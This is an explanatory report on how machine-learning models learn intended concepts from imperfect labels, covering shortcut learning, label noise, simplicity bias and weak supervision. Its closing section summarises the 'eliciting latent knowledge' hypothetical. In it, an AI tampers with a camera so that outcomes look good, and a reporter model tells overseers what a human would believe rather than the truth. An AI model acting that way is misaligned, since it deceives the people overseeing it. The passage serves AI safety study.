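# Learning intended concepts from loosely correlated supervision

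## Why the same labels fit many concepts

A machine-learning system learns from a supervision signal, such as a label on a photograph, a caption from a web page, a person's choice between two answers, or a score at the end of a game. Designers supply the signal to teach the system some property or goal, called the intended concept, which they usually cannot write down as a program. The signal rarely matches the concept exactly. Captions omit much of what a picture shows, labellers make mistakes, and a score can go up for reasons that only tend to accompany success. In this report, coupling means how closely the signal tracks the concept. It is loose when the two often differ, or when the signal carries little information.

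Models can work well even when their supervision is only loosely correlated with the intended concept. For example, models trained on noisy web data usually recognise cows. But a model can also learn to rely on a shortcut, which is a property that predicts the signal in training but isn't part of the intended concept.

### What the labels settle

In ordinary training, designers choose a neural network with many adjustable numbers (its weights) and a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction f(x) is when the label is y. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as it can:

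(1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

This formula does not include the intended concept. Two rules that give the same answers on those n examples get the same score, even if they disagree on every other example.

Suppose 500 photographs in a set of 1,000 contain a cow. Cows mostly stand on grass, so "contains grass" agrees with "contains a cow" in 950 of the photographs. The other 50 show 25 cows on beaches and roads and 25 empty meadows. If every label is correct, the cow rule scores 100% and the grass rule 95%. Those 50 photographs are the conflict cases, and they are the only evidence against the grass rule. Without them, both rules score 100%, and a million more photographs like the remaining 950 would not separate them. Even with the conflict cases included, a third rule, "grass, except in these 50 photographs", also scores 100% by memorising the exceptions, and a large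 network has more than enough capacity to do this.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial image tagger a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows by the sea, it returned "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They then measured the problem using photos from automatic wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds hardly change. A classifier had an error rate of 19% at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, so the error rate at new sites was still more than double.

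An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and repeats its coincidences, so it cannot expose a rule that relies on them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate the classes. The network learned position, and only testing on out-of-distribution images (ones drawn from different circumstances, here with the objects moved) revealed this.

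Such failures arise in two situations, which call for different remedies. In the first, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they already suspect, so any learner that maximises accuracy should use the ink. In the second, the data fit several solutions equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. They retrained image, medical and language models while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed steady, but behaviour on stress tests varied from one run to the next. The intended concept may well be among the equally accurate solutions, but held-out accuracy can't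 distinguish it from the others.

Average accuracy hides a model's reliance on a shortcut, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They split the test data by label and suspected shortcut, compute accuracy in each group, and take the lowest. The cow photographs form four groups (cow or no cow, grass or no grass). The grass rule averages 95% and has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a standard benchmark, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds that usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A conventionally trained network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a task of identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy on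 Waterbirds was 100% in every group, so the network had fitted all 56 images of waterbirds on land but generalised only partly to new ones.

### Five kinds of looseness

A signal can come apart from its concept in several ways:

- Random error is a mistake that nobody could predict from the input. A tired labeller hits the wrong key.
- Patterned error is a mistake that one can predict from the input. A labeller working from thumbnails ticks "cow" for every green field.
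- Omission leaves part of the concept or scene unmentioned. Somebody captions a photograph of a cow "Our week in the Alps". (CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, learned from web captions, where this happens all the time.)
- Sparsity means that the signal seldom arrives. A student writes essays all year and gets one mark in June.
- Vagueness means that the signal names an aim without settling particular cases. A parent tells a child to "be good at Grandma's".

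These flaws in supervision affect the 50 conflict cases very differently. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, the cow rule's lead over the grass rule shrinks from 50 photographs to about 40. The thumbnail labeller does far more damage with fewer mistakes. If that labeller gets all 50 conflict cases wrong and nothing else, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but the grass rule scores 100% and the cow rule 95%. Omission and sparsity leave fewer useful conflict cases. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach captioned "Lovely weather" does little to rule out the grass rule. When the signal is vague, what the learner learns depends largely on what it already takes "good" to mean.

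### Two rival expectations

Beery and colleagues note that image collections from many photographers and places let algorithms average over personal style and irrelevant clutter, but that the context can stay strongly biased. An optimist about loose supervision can argue that imprecise signals come from many sources and err in many directions, so their quirks should cancel. If a thousand people photograph cows with different cameras in different weather, and describe them in different words, the cow recurs across all of them. On this view, a learner with one exact specification might latch onto its incidental details, whereas a learner with a thousand rough hints has to find the shared element, which is the whole concept.

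Pessimists focus on the examples where a shortcut and the intended concept predict different labels. These few examples could rule the shortcut out, but imprecise supervision blurs them along with the incidental details. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove shortcut opportunities, because the biases are systematic, and that data alone rarely constrain a model enough. Qiao and Low (2024) proved in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that even purely random label errors can favor shortcuts in a simple linear model when data are finite, though they found no clear matching effect on real datasets.

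Much of the disagreement is about whether incidental details vary independently of the concept. Averaging over many signals removes the influence of details that do, such as camera brand. But grass tends to appear with cows, so averaging over a thousand signals makes its link to the label clearer. The pessimist's argument is stronger here. The optimist can still reply that when the data fit several concepts equally well, something in the learner determines which one it learns, and this might favour the intended concept.

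### Testing for the whole concept

Optimists hope that a model will learn a concept "holistically". This term is vague, but one testable meaning is that the model still recognises the concept when any single cue is missing or contradicted. For example, it would still recognise a cow with no grass around it, a cow in silhouette, or a cow painted blue.

Testing a network by removing a cue can give different results from testing it by contradicting that cue. In the best-known contradiction test, standard image networks classified a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. A network that gives texture slightly more weight than shape would make the same choice as one that ignores shape, so the result does not show that these networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape, as many researchers concluded. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll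 and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time. They found that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. The pattern also varied by field, with medical-imaging models relying on colour and remote-sensing models relying more on texture.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used another check, replacing one part of each input with the same part of a randomly chosen example. This breaks that part's link with the label and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the model depended entirely on that part, and if accuracy stays the same, the model ignored it.

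### Why some features win

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules first and often to stop there. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one of their datasets, each image stacks a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on a photograph (car or truck), and either half predicts the label. Four large image networks all learned to use only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In a synthetic dataset, the networks relied only on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though several complex features were always right, so their accuracy stayed at about 95%. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks reached 100% accuracy.

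The extent of this neglect is debatable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and reports that networks generally do attend to the photograph, if their leading spectral components are treated as their most important features. A network may therefore contain information about a feature even when its answers don't show it.

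When several cues fit the labels equally well, networks prefer some over others in a fairly regular order. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that they tend to learn colour before orientation, and attributed this to simple cues occupying far more of the space of possible weight settings. On face photographs, networks tended to use ethnicity as a shortcut more readily than age.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism for this. Under the usual classification loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to how wrong the current prediction is. This influence is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The factor is 0.5 for an undecided example (m = 0) and about 0.007 for one the network already gets right with m = 5. Once the network can confidently classify the 950 easy photographs from a fast-to-learn feature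 such as grass, they have almost no further influence, so the network learns little more from them about what a cow looks like. The conflict cases still have a strong influence, but there are only 50 of them, few enough for the network to memorise.

Simplicity is only part of what makes a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability (roughly, salience), how easily a network can extract it. In their experiments, networks relied on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one, and deeper networks showed this bias more strongly. In their theory, which covers two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions, a purely linear network has no such bias, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a ×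 μ, where a is the feature's amplification in the input and μ grows with its predictivity. By that formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is about 1.24 times as great. A background that fills most of the picture could easily have that advantage. On Waterbirds images, networks used the background more than its predictivity warranted, and shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on the conflict cases.

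In more recent work, the bias depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits to state and the cow rule 5,000 (invented figures). If the grass rule is wrong 5% of the time, corrections add about 0.29 bits per photograph. For 1,000 photographs, the grass description totals about 390 bits, far shorter than the cow description, which becomes the shorter one only beyond some 17,000 photographs. If the grass rule were wrong 20% of the time, the switch would come at about 6,800. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with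 the predicted ones. When the colour shortcut was noisier, networks abandoned it with less data. More data helped at first, but with still more, networks moved from the digit's shape to an elaborate watermark that predicted the label better in that dataset and would be useless elsewhere.

Architecture also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with plainer networks on artificial puzzles that varied predictivity and availability separately. The Transformers did better with noisy labels but worse with features that were hard to extract. They also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. If the result holds for larger systems, random label errors are less of a concern for them than a subtle concept with an easily learned substitute.

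The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can also determine which concept a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a digit-recognition task with a misleading pixel. Plain gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit. Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, did better when the pixel was bright.

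Rewards, like labels, can fit more than one concept. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking red objects and seeking crosses, but the agents tended to favour shape over colour. Agents later trained on a second object kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them.

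## Random label errors and the cost of shortcuts

Random errors look like the least harmful of the five kinds of looseness. Suppose a tired labeller mislabels a random 20% of the cow photographs. The intended concept, "contains a cow", still agrees with about 80% of the labels, and no other rule has a higher expected score.

This remains true when a shortcut competes with the concept. Let η be the probability that a label is wrong, and γ the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the true label. A classifier that uses the core features disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. One that uses the shortcut disagrees with correct labels on conflict cases and with wrong labels everywhere else, which comes to (1−γ)(1−η) + γη. (With only two classes, a wrong label on a conflict case agrees with the shortcut.) The difference is the core classifier's advantage:

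(1−γ)(1−η) + γη − η = (1−γ)(1−η) − (1−γ)η = (1−γ)(1−2η)

This is positive whenever γ is below 1 and η is below one half. With unlimited data, random errors should therefore make a model less confident but no less correct. Qiao and Low show that the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 1−η. For K classes, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that networks which approach the best possible classifier as data grow still do so if the error rate is below (K−1)/K, or 90% for ten classes.

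A similar guarantee exists for shortcuts in linear regression. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that when examples outnumber features, ordinary least squares recovers the true weights plus a term that comes from the label errors and averages to zero, so the expected reliance on the shortcut is zero. Penalising large weights creates some reliance, even when the penalty is the one that minimises ordinary test error. In their model, having many more weights than the data require acts like such a penalty. Since neural networks often have more weights than training examples, the guarantee may not cover them.

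### Counting what each rule must memorise

Because a large network can memorise exceptions, it can fit every training label with either rule, but the two rules leave it different numbers of exceptions. Qiao and Low's finite-sample analysis uses the same two fractions as above, now as counts of memorised examples. For 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, they give:

| Error rate η | Core rule memorises | Shortcut memorises | Core rule's advantage |
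|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 260 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 | 20 |

In the middle row, 20 of the 100 conflict cases have wrong labels that match the shortcut, and the other 80 have labels that match the core rule, so the core rule fits 60 more labels than the shortcut. Both rules fail on the 180 mislabeled examples among the other 900, so those errors don't change the gap.

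### Why the shortcut can win anyway

An advantage of 20 examples still counts, but so does how hard each rule is to learn. Qiao and Low study a linear classifier whose inputs contain core features, shortcut features and a much larger number of nuisance features. The nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label. They identify each example, much as the exact arrangement of clouds might identify a photograph, so the classifier can use them to memorise examples.

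Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights step by step, has a preference among the solutions that fit every label. In this setting it moves towards the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights that still classifies every training example by a fixed margin. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so memorising one example hardly affects the others, and each adds roughly the same amount C to the squared norm. Write a for the squared norm of the core weights in the best core-only solution, and b for that of the shortcut weights in the best shortcut-only solution. The totals are then approximately:

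- core solution: a + nηC
- shortcut solution: b + n[(1−γ)(1−η) + γη]C

Theorem 4.2 follows by subtraction. If a − b ≥ n(1−γ)(1−2η)C, then with high probability the core solution's norm is at least as large as the shortcut solution's, so gradient descent is not biased toward the core solution.

Suppose the core rule's weights add 50C more to the norm than the shortcut's (an invented figure). With clean labels, the core rule needs 100C less for memorisation, so its total norm is smaller. At η = 0.25 the difference in memorisation falls to 50C and the two totals are equal. At η = 0.4 it is only 20C, so the shortcut has the smaller total norm, even though it still gets more training labels wrong before memorisation. With 10,000 examples at the same error rate, the difference would be 200C and the core rule would again have the smaller total norm.

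The theorem assumes that the core features alone would separate the classes perfectly if the labels were clean, that the core rule needs weights at least as large as the shortcut's, and that the label errors are independent of the input. Qiao and Low also suppose that training finds the shortcut first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives some support for this in a nonlinear two-layer network, where a shortcut with the strongest possible correlation suppresses learning of the intended signal.

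The theorem compares a solution that uses only the core rule with one that uses only the shortcut, but real training can mix them. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture may have a smaller norm than the shortcut-only solution. So when the theorem's condition holds, training should not settle on the core rule alone, but the theorem doesn't determine how heavily the resulting classifier will use the shortcut. If the condition fails, training still isn't guaranteed to find the core rule.

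### Simulations and real photographs

Qiao and Low simulated this with 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance features and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time, which left ten conflict cases. The core and shortcut features were equally noisy. With clean labels, the classifier handled new conflict cases almost perfectly. As they added random label errors, its error rate rose much more on these minority groups than on the majority. As the theory suggests, the shortcut-only solution had the larger norm when labels were clean but tended to have the smaller norm when they were noisy. More data reduced the classifier's errors in every group.

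They found the same effect in a small network trained on coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 97.1% with clean labels, 77.8% with 10% random errors and 39.5% with 25%. The last figure is worse than guessing, because colour matched the wrong class in most test images. One training method designed to ignore unstable correlations still reached 73.2%.

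On real photographs, with networks pretrained on a large image collection, such methods did not consistently outperform plain training. The label errors still did harm. One Waterbirds experiment sampled the four groups equally, which removes most of the background's value as a shortcut. There, 10% random errors cut plain training's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% and its average accuracy from 91.9% to 63.6%. In a version that kept the groups imbalanced, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% and the average from 90.3% to 73.5%, so the gap stayed at about nine points. The theory predicts extra damage to the conflict cases, but in both experiments average accuracy fell about as much as worst-group accuracy.

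Qiao and Low suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. The shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the concept. In celebrity photographs, gender could be harder to learn than blond hair, which would make a − b small or negative. Finally, the methods they compared need the shortcut's reliability to differ between training subsets, and here it differed by less than two percentage points.

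The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. With 25% errors, plain training fitted 74.5% of the wrong labels on the coloured digits and 58.4% on Waterbirds. With 10% errors, it fitted 31.7% and 33.4%, so pretraining made no visible difference at that rate.

### Model size and memorisation

Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data. It usually improves average accuracy, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that it can also greatly increase error on the group the model does worst on. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair, giving rare groups extra weight in the loss. Worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for the widest networks, which fitted every training example.

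Model size alone did not cause this. Without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. In simulations, larger models were worse only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the core features. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut, an overparameterized model had the lowest worst-group error. They argue that large models tend to learn the solution that requires less memorisation. If the core features are noisy, relying on the shortcut may leave fewer exceptions to memorise, even when the labels are correct.

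In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the role of memorisation by comparing two datasets without label errors, only one of which included details that identified individual examples. In both, the background (grass or sand) matched the animal (cow or camel) 90% of the time and was easier to learn. Without the identifying details, the model learned the background first but then switched to the animal, because it had no other way to fit the examples where the background and animal didn't match. When the details were present, it memorised those examples and kept using the background.

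Real networks seem to do the same. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that networks fit minority examples with a small set of neurons that hardly affect the majority. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that a fixed disturbance to a fully trained network's inputs flips its predictions far more often on examples that go against the shortcut.

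Memorising wrong labels doesn't have to hurt the worst group, though. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove that a linear model can fit corrupted labels and still have a very low worst-group error if it has far more features than examples, the core signal is at least as strong as the shortcut signal, and the loss is tuned to the group sizes. So the harm depends on which perfectly fitting solution training selects.

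### How networks tolerate heavy noise

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, yet a network reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, another network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one.

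This is compatible with Qiao and Low's theorem, partly because Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones, and the number of correct ones mattered. Reaching 90% on the digits took about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Noise lowers accuracy more when errors replace correct labels in a dataset of fixed size. In *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), plain training on CIFAR-10 scored 86.3% with 20% of labels flipped, 76.2% with 60% and 59.3% with 80%. A method that modelled the errors separately scored 93.2%, 86.8% and 68.3% at the same noise levels.

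The number of classes also matters. With ten classes, random errors spread over nine wrong answers, so a wrong label on a conflict case matches the shortcut's answer only one time in nine. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks tolerated such errors as long as the correct label remained the most common, even by a small margin. Repeating the earlier count for K classes gives a core advantage of (1−γ)(1 − ηK/(K−1)). At an error rate of 40%, the core rule keeps about 56 of its 100-example advantage with ten classes and 20 with two.

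Rolnick and colleagues also drew their test images from the same source as the training images, so the high accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut.

When training stops also matters. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn from noisy labels in two stages. It first fits all the correctly labelled examples and predicts the true class of the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the wrong labels, and its test accuracy falls. Stopping after the first stage avoids this, but the training data in the proof contain no shortcut. If a network has learned "grass" in the first stage, the correct label on a cow on a beach conflicts with its prediction, just as a wrong label would. Stopping early would then avoid memorising the wrong labels but could leave the shortcut in place.

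Random errors therefore mainly lower accuracy when correct examples are plentiful and mistakes are spread over many classes. They are more likely to favour a shortcut when there are two classes and few conflict cases, the shortcut is much easier to learn, and training continues until the network fits every label.

Random label errors can interfere with methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Many of these methods look for examples with a high loss, expecting to find cases where the shortcut gives the wrong label, but mislabelled examples have a high loss too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a standard method that concentrates on the worst-performing group. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with clean labels to 72.9% with 10% random errors and 52.2% with 30%.

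Their own method gives more weight to training images that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set, and it still reached 85.3% with 30% label errors. The noisy data evidently contained enough information to learn to recognize the birds when a small trusted sample was used to choose which examples to learn from.

Jo and colleagues also confined the errors to the two minority groups, which makes the errors partly predictable from the image. The worst-group accuracy of an earlier method, which corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples, fell from 88.1% when 10% of the minority labels were wrong to 7.5% when 60% were wrong. Those 60% are only about 3% of all training labels.

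## Label errors that follow a pattern

In Jo and colleagues' last experiment, when 60% of the minority labels were wrong, most waterbirds on land were labeled "landbird". A model that matched the labels as closely as possible would classify these birds as landbirds, and more data from the same source would only make it more confident.

With two classes, random errors have the same rate η for every input, so they can't make the wrong label more likely than the right one while η is below one half. When errors follow a pattern, the rate η(x) varies with the input x and can exceed one half for some inputs even if the overall rate is low. A labeller who marks every green field as "cow" may be wrong only a few percent of the time overall, but η(x) is 1 for an empty meadow.

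Researchers simulate label errors that follow a pattern to different degrees, and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, a 2026 paper on correcting noisy labels, distinguishes three types. Symmetric noise is random error. Pair noise favours a particular wrong class, and is harder to deal with because the wrong labels look plausible. Instance-dependent noise comes closest to the mistakes people make. It varies with the image, so two pictures of the same class can have different chances of being mislabelled. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as a measurement with a systematic and a random component, and traces errors to ambiguous items, annotators' regular tendencies, and factors that vary within the same person.

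### Learning the labeller

Marty and colleagues' method of counting bits shows why the amount of data matters. Take an illustration with invented figures, not drawn from any study. A company labels photographs for cows and gets 3% of them wrong, always through the same habit. A learner that states only the concept has to treat these mistakes as noise, and correcting them costs

0.03 × log₂(1/0.03) + 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) ≈ 0.194 bits per label

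A second learner encodes the concept plus a model of the labeller's habit. This takes 10,000 more bits, but it predicts every label and needs no corrections. The savings on corrections offset the extra bits after 10,000 / 0.194, or about 51,000 labels. Beyond that point, the labelling process fits the data better than the concept alone.

If the same 3% of errors were random, a model of the labeller would predict none of them. Both learners would need 0.194 bits per label to encode the errors, and the concept would stay 10,000 bits shorter than the labeller model regardless of the number of labels. More data therefore helps when errors are random but eventually favours the wrong rule when they follow a pattern.

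More careful labelling delays the crossover, but by a smaller factor than it reduces errors. At an error rate of 0.3%, corrections take about 0.029 bits per label and the crossover comes at about 340,000 labels. Cutting errors tenfold allows less than seven times as many labels before the crossover.

The habit doesn't have to be perfectly regular either. Suppose all the mistakes fall on 6% of the photographs, and the labeller mislabels half of them. Knowing which photographs they are saves about 0.134 bits per label, so the crossover comes at about 74,000 labels. The model would then become unsure about those photographs rather than confidently wrong.

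Real networks only roughly follow this accounting, and the 10,000 bits are a guess. Some habits take far fewer bits to learn. A crude one such as "tick cow when the thumbnail is green" may be shorter to state than the concept itself, as the grass rule is.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A pretrained model already has many relevant concepts, so the intended behaviour may be the simplest fit to the feedback, and the model may then not learn scattered mistakes. But they expect it to learn errors that fit a simple habit, such as agreeing with the user, because learning the habit can remove a lot of loss at once.

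### Twenty percent wrong, in two ways

In a small experiment, Khan and Misri (2026), *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error at the same rate. They fine-tuned a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as which department should handle it. A large language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training messages. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels and tested on 1,065 new messages whose labels they left alone. For patterned errors, they always replaced an option with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels were most likely to choose in its place.

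| Training labels replaced | Change from 86.9% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, patterned | −7.4 points |

Patterned errors did more than twice as much damage as random errors at the same rate, and almost as much as random errors at double the rate. Within each option, the correct label was still four times as common as the wrong one, so with unlimited data the best answer to a clear-cut message would not have changed. The one-half threshold therefore doesn't protect a model that has only a few thousand examples.

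Each figure comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also chose the tempting options using the test messages, which may exaggerate the gap. They didn't try replacing each option with a fixed but arbitrary wrong one, so the harm might come from the wrong labels being concentrated on one option, or from that option being easy to confuse with the right one.

The paper's labels probably contained some patterned errors already. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the same tempting option that the paper had used for its patterned errors. By interpolating between runs, the paper estimates that a 3.5% error rate would lower the score by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were patterned.

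Tempting options are a special problem because the model already leans towards them. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves at test time, measures label errors separately for questions the model already gets right and questions it gets wrong. Two sources of labels with the same error rate can affect training differently, because errors that fall mostly on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes. Pretraining can help a model resist a labeller's mistake, but probably not if the model already makes the same mistake.

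### Checking crude rules against each other

A designer with several imperfect signals can compare them. In weak supervision, also called data programming, experts write crude rules that label examples automatically. *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2023) gives the example of a rule that labels a restaurant review as positive if it contains the word "delicious". A rule may abstain when it doesn't apply. Software such as Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is and combines the rules' outputs into one label per example. An ordinary model is then trained on these labels.

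A rule of this kind is a short program that reads the input, so its errors follow a pattern. For example, "anything but delicious" gets a positive label every time.

Since nobody has the true labels, the software has to work out each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. The simplest method needs three rules and an assumption called conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, a mistake by one rule reveals nothing about whether another rule is wrong. Suppose rule i is right with probability pᵢ in both of two classes. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

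qᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Now let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rule, and let mᵢⱼ = 2qᵢⱼ − 1. The equation then simplifies to mᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Three rules give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first rule is

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

The equations also allow a negative root, because three rules that are wrong as often as these are right would agree with each other just as often. So the designer also has to assume that most of the rules are more accurate than chance.

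Suppose rule A is right 90% of the time and rules B and C are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, A agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and B and C agree with each other 58% of the time. This gives m values of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The formula then gives √(0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16) = 0.8 for A, which corresponds to its true accuracy of 90%.

But suppose B looks for grass and C looks for green pixels. They now make mostly the same mistakes and agree 90% of the time. Their true accuracies and their agreement with A are the same as before.

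| | B and C agree | Estimate for A (truly 90%) | Estimate for B and C (truly 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 58% | 90% | 70% |
| Shared mistakes | 90% | 68% | 95% |

The method treats agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate, so it lowers its reliability estimate for A, the only good rule, when A disagrees with them. In the first case, a vote weighted by estimated reliability follows A, and the merged labels are 90% accurate. In the second, B and C outvote A whenever they agree, and accuracy falls to 74%. Most of the errors follow the grass, so learning the shortcut helps a model fit these labels.

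A designer who knows that B and C overlap can add a fourth, independent rule and apply the formula to A, B and the new rule. A mistake that all the rules share is harder to handle. The formula recovers each rule's accuracy at predicting whatever hidden property makes the rules' remaining errors independent. If every rule responds to grass, that property may be grass rather than the intended concept.

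The idea dates back to at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene combined labels from human annotators of unknown reliability. Snorkel's approach grew out of a 2016 paper by Ratner and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues introduced a method based on triplets of rules in 2020. In practice, estimating reliability often gains little over counting votes. Sam and Kolter found that, across five text-classification datasets, accuracy with Snorkel's labels ranged from 1.9 points below to 1.3 points above accuracy with majority vote. One triplet method reached 81.0% on Yelp reviews, compared with 77.1% for majority vote, but was 2.3 points worse than majority vote on YouTube comments.

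Weak signals work best together when they fail on different examples. *Incidental Supervision* (Roth, 2017) describes learning to transliterate names, such as writing "Hussein" in Russian, without a list of matching pairs. News services in different languages cover the same events, so mentions of a name rise and fall at about the same time in English and Russian papers. "Iraq" may follow nearly the same curve as "Hussein", but it sounds different, so phonetic similarity can rule it out. Timing can often separate unrelated names that sound alike. Roth calls such signals incidental supervision because they exist independently of the task. These two signals have different causes (news events and pronunciation), so they are less likely to share a mistake than two rules that both depend on the color green.

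### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Human labellers can share a mistake too, and comparing their answers won't expose it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a well-known argument about AI safety on this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some forecasts look good only because the actions would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the footage correctly, even though the footage doesn't show it.

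An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People provide training answers for scenes they can judge with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would then do well:

- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

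The two give the same answer whenever people judge a scene correctly, but they differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when the answer matters most.

If people make predictable mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator can copy them and get a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues write that avoiding this requires, in some sense, zero systematic error. Even with perfect answers, the two reporters only get the same loss, so the outcome depends on which reporter the training process tends to find.

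A preference for the translator could outweigh a few mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the translator takes 10,000 fewer bits to describe than the simulator and that there are a billion training answers. By the same arithmetic as before, the simulator becomes the better fit once people make about 440 mistakes that it can predict, which is fewer than one per two million answers.

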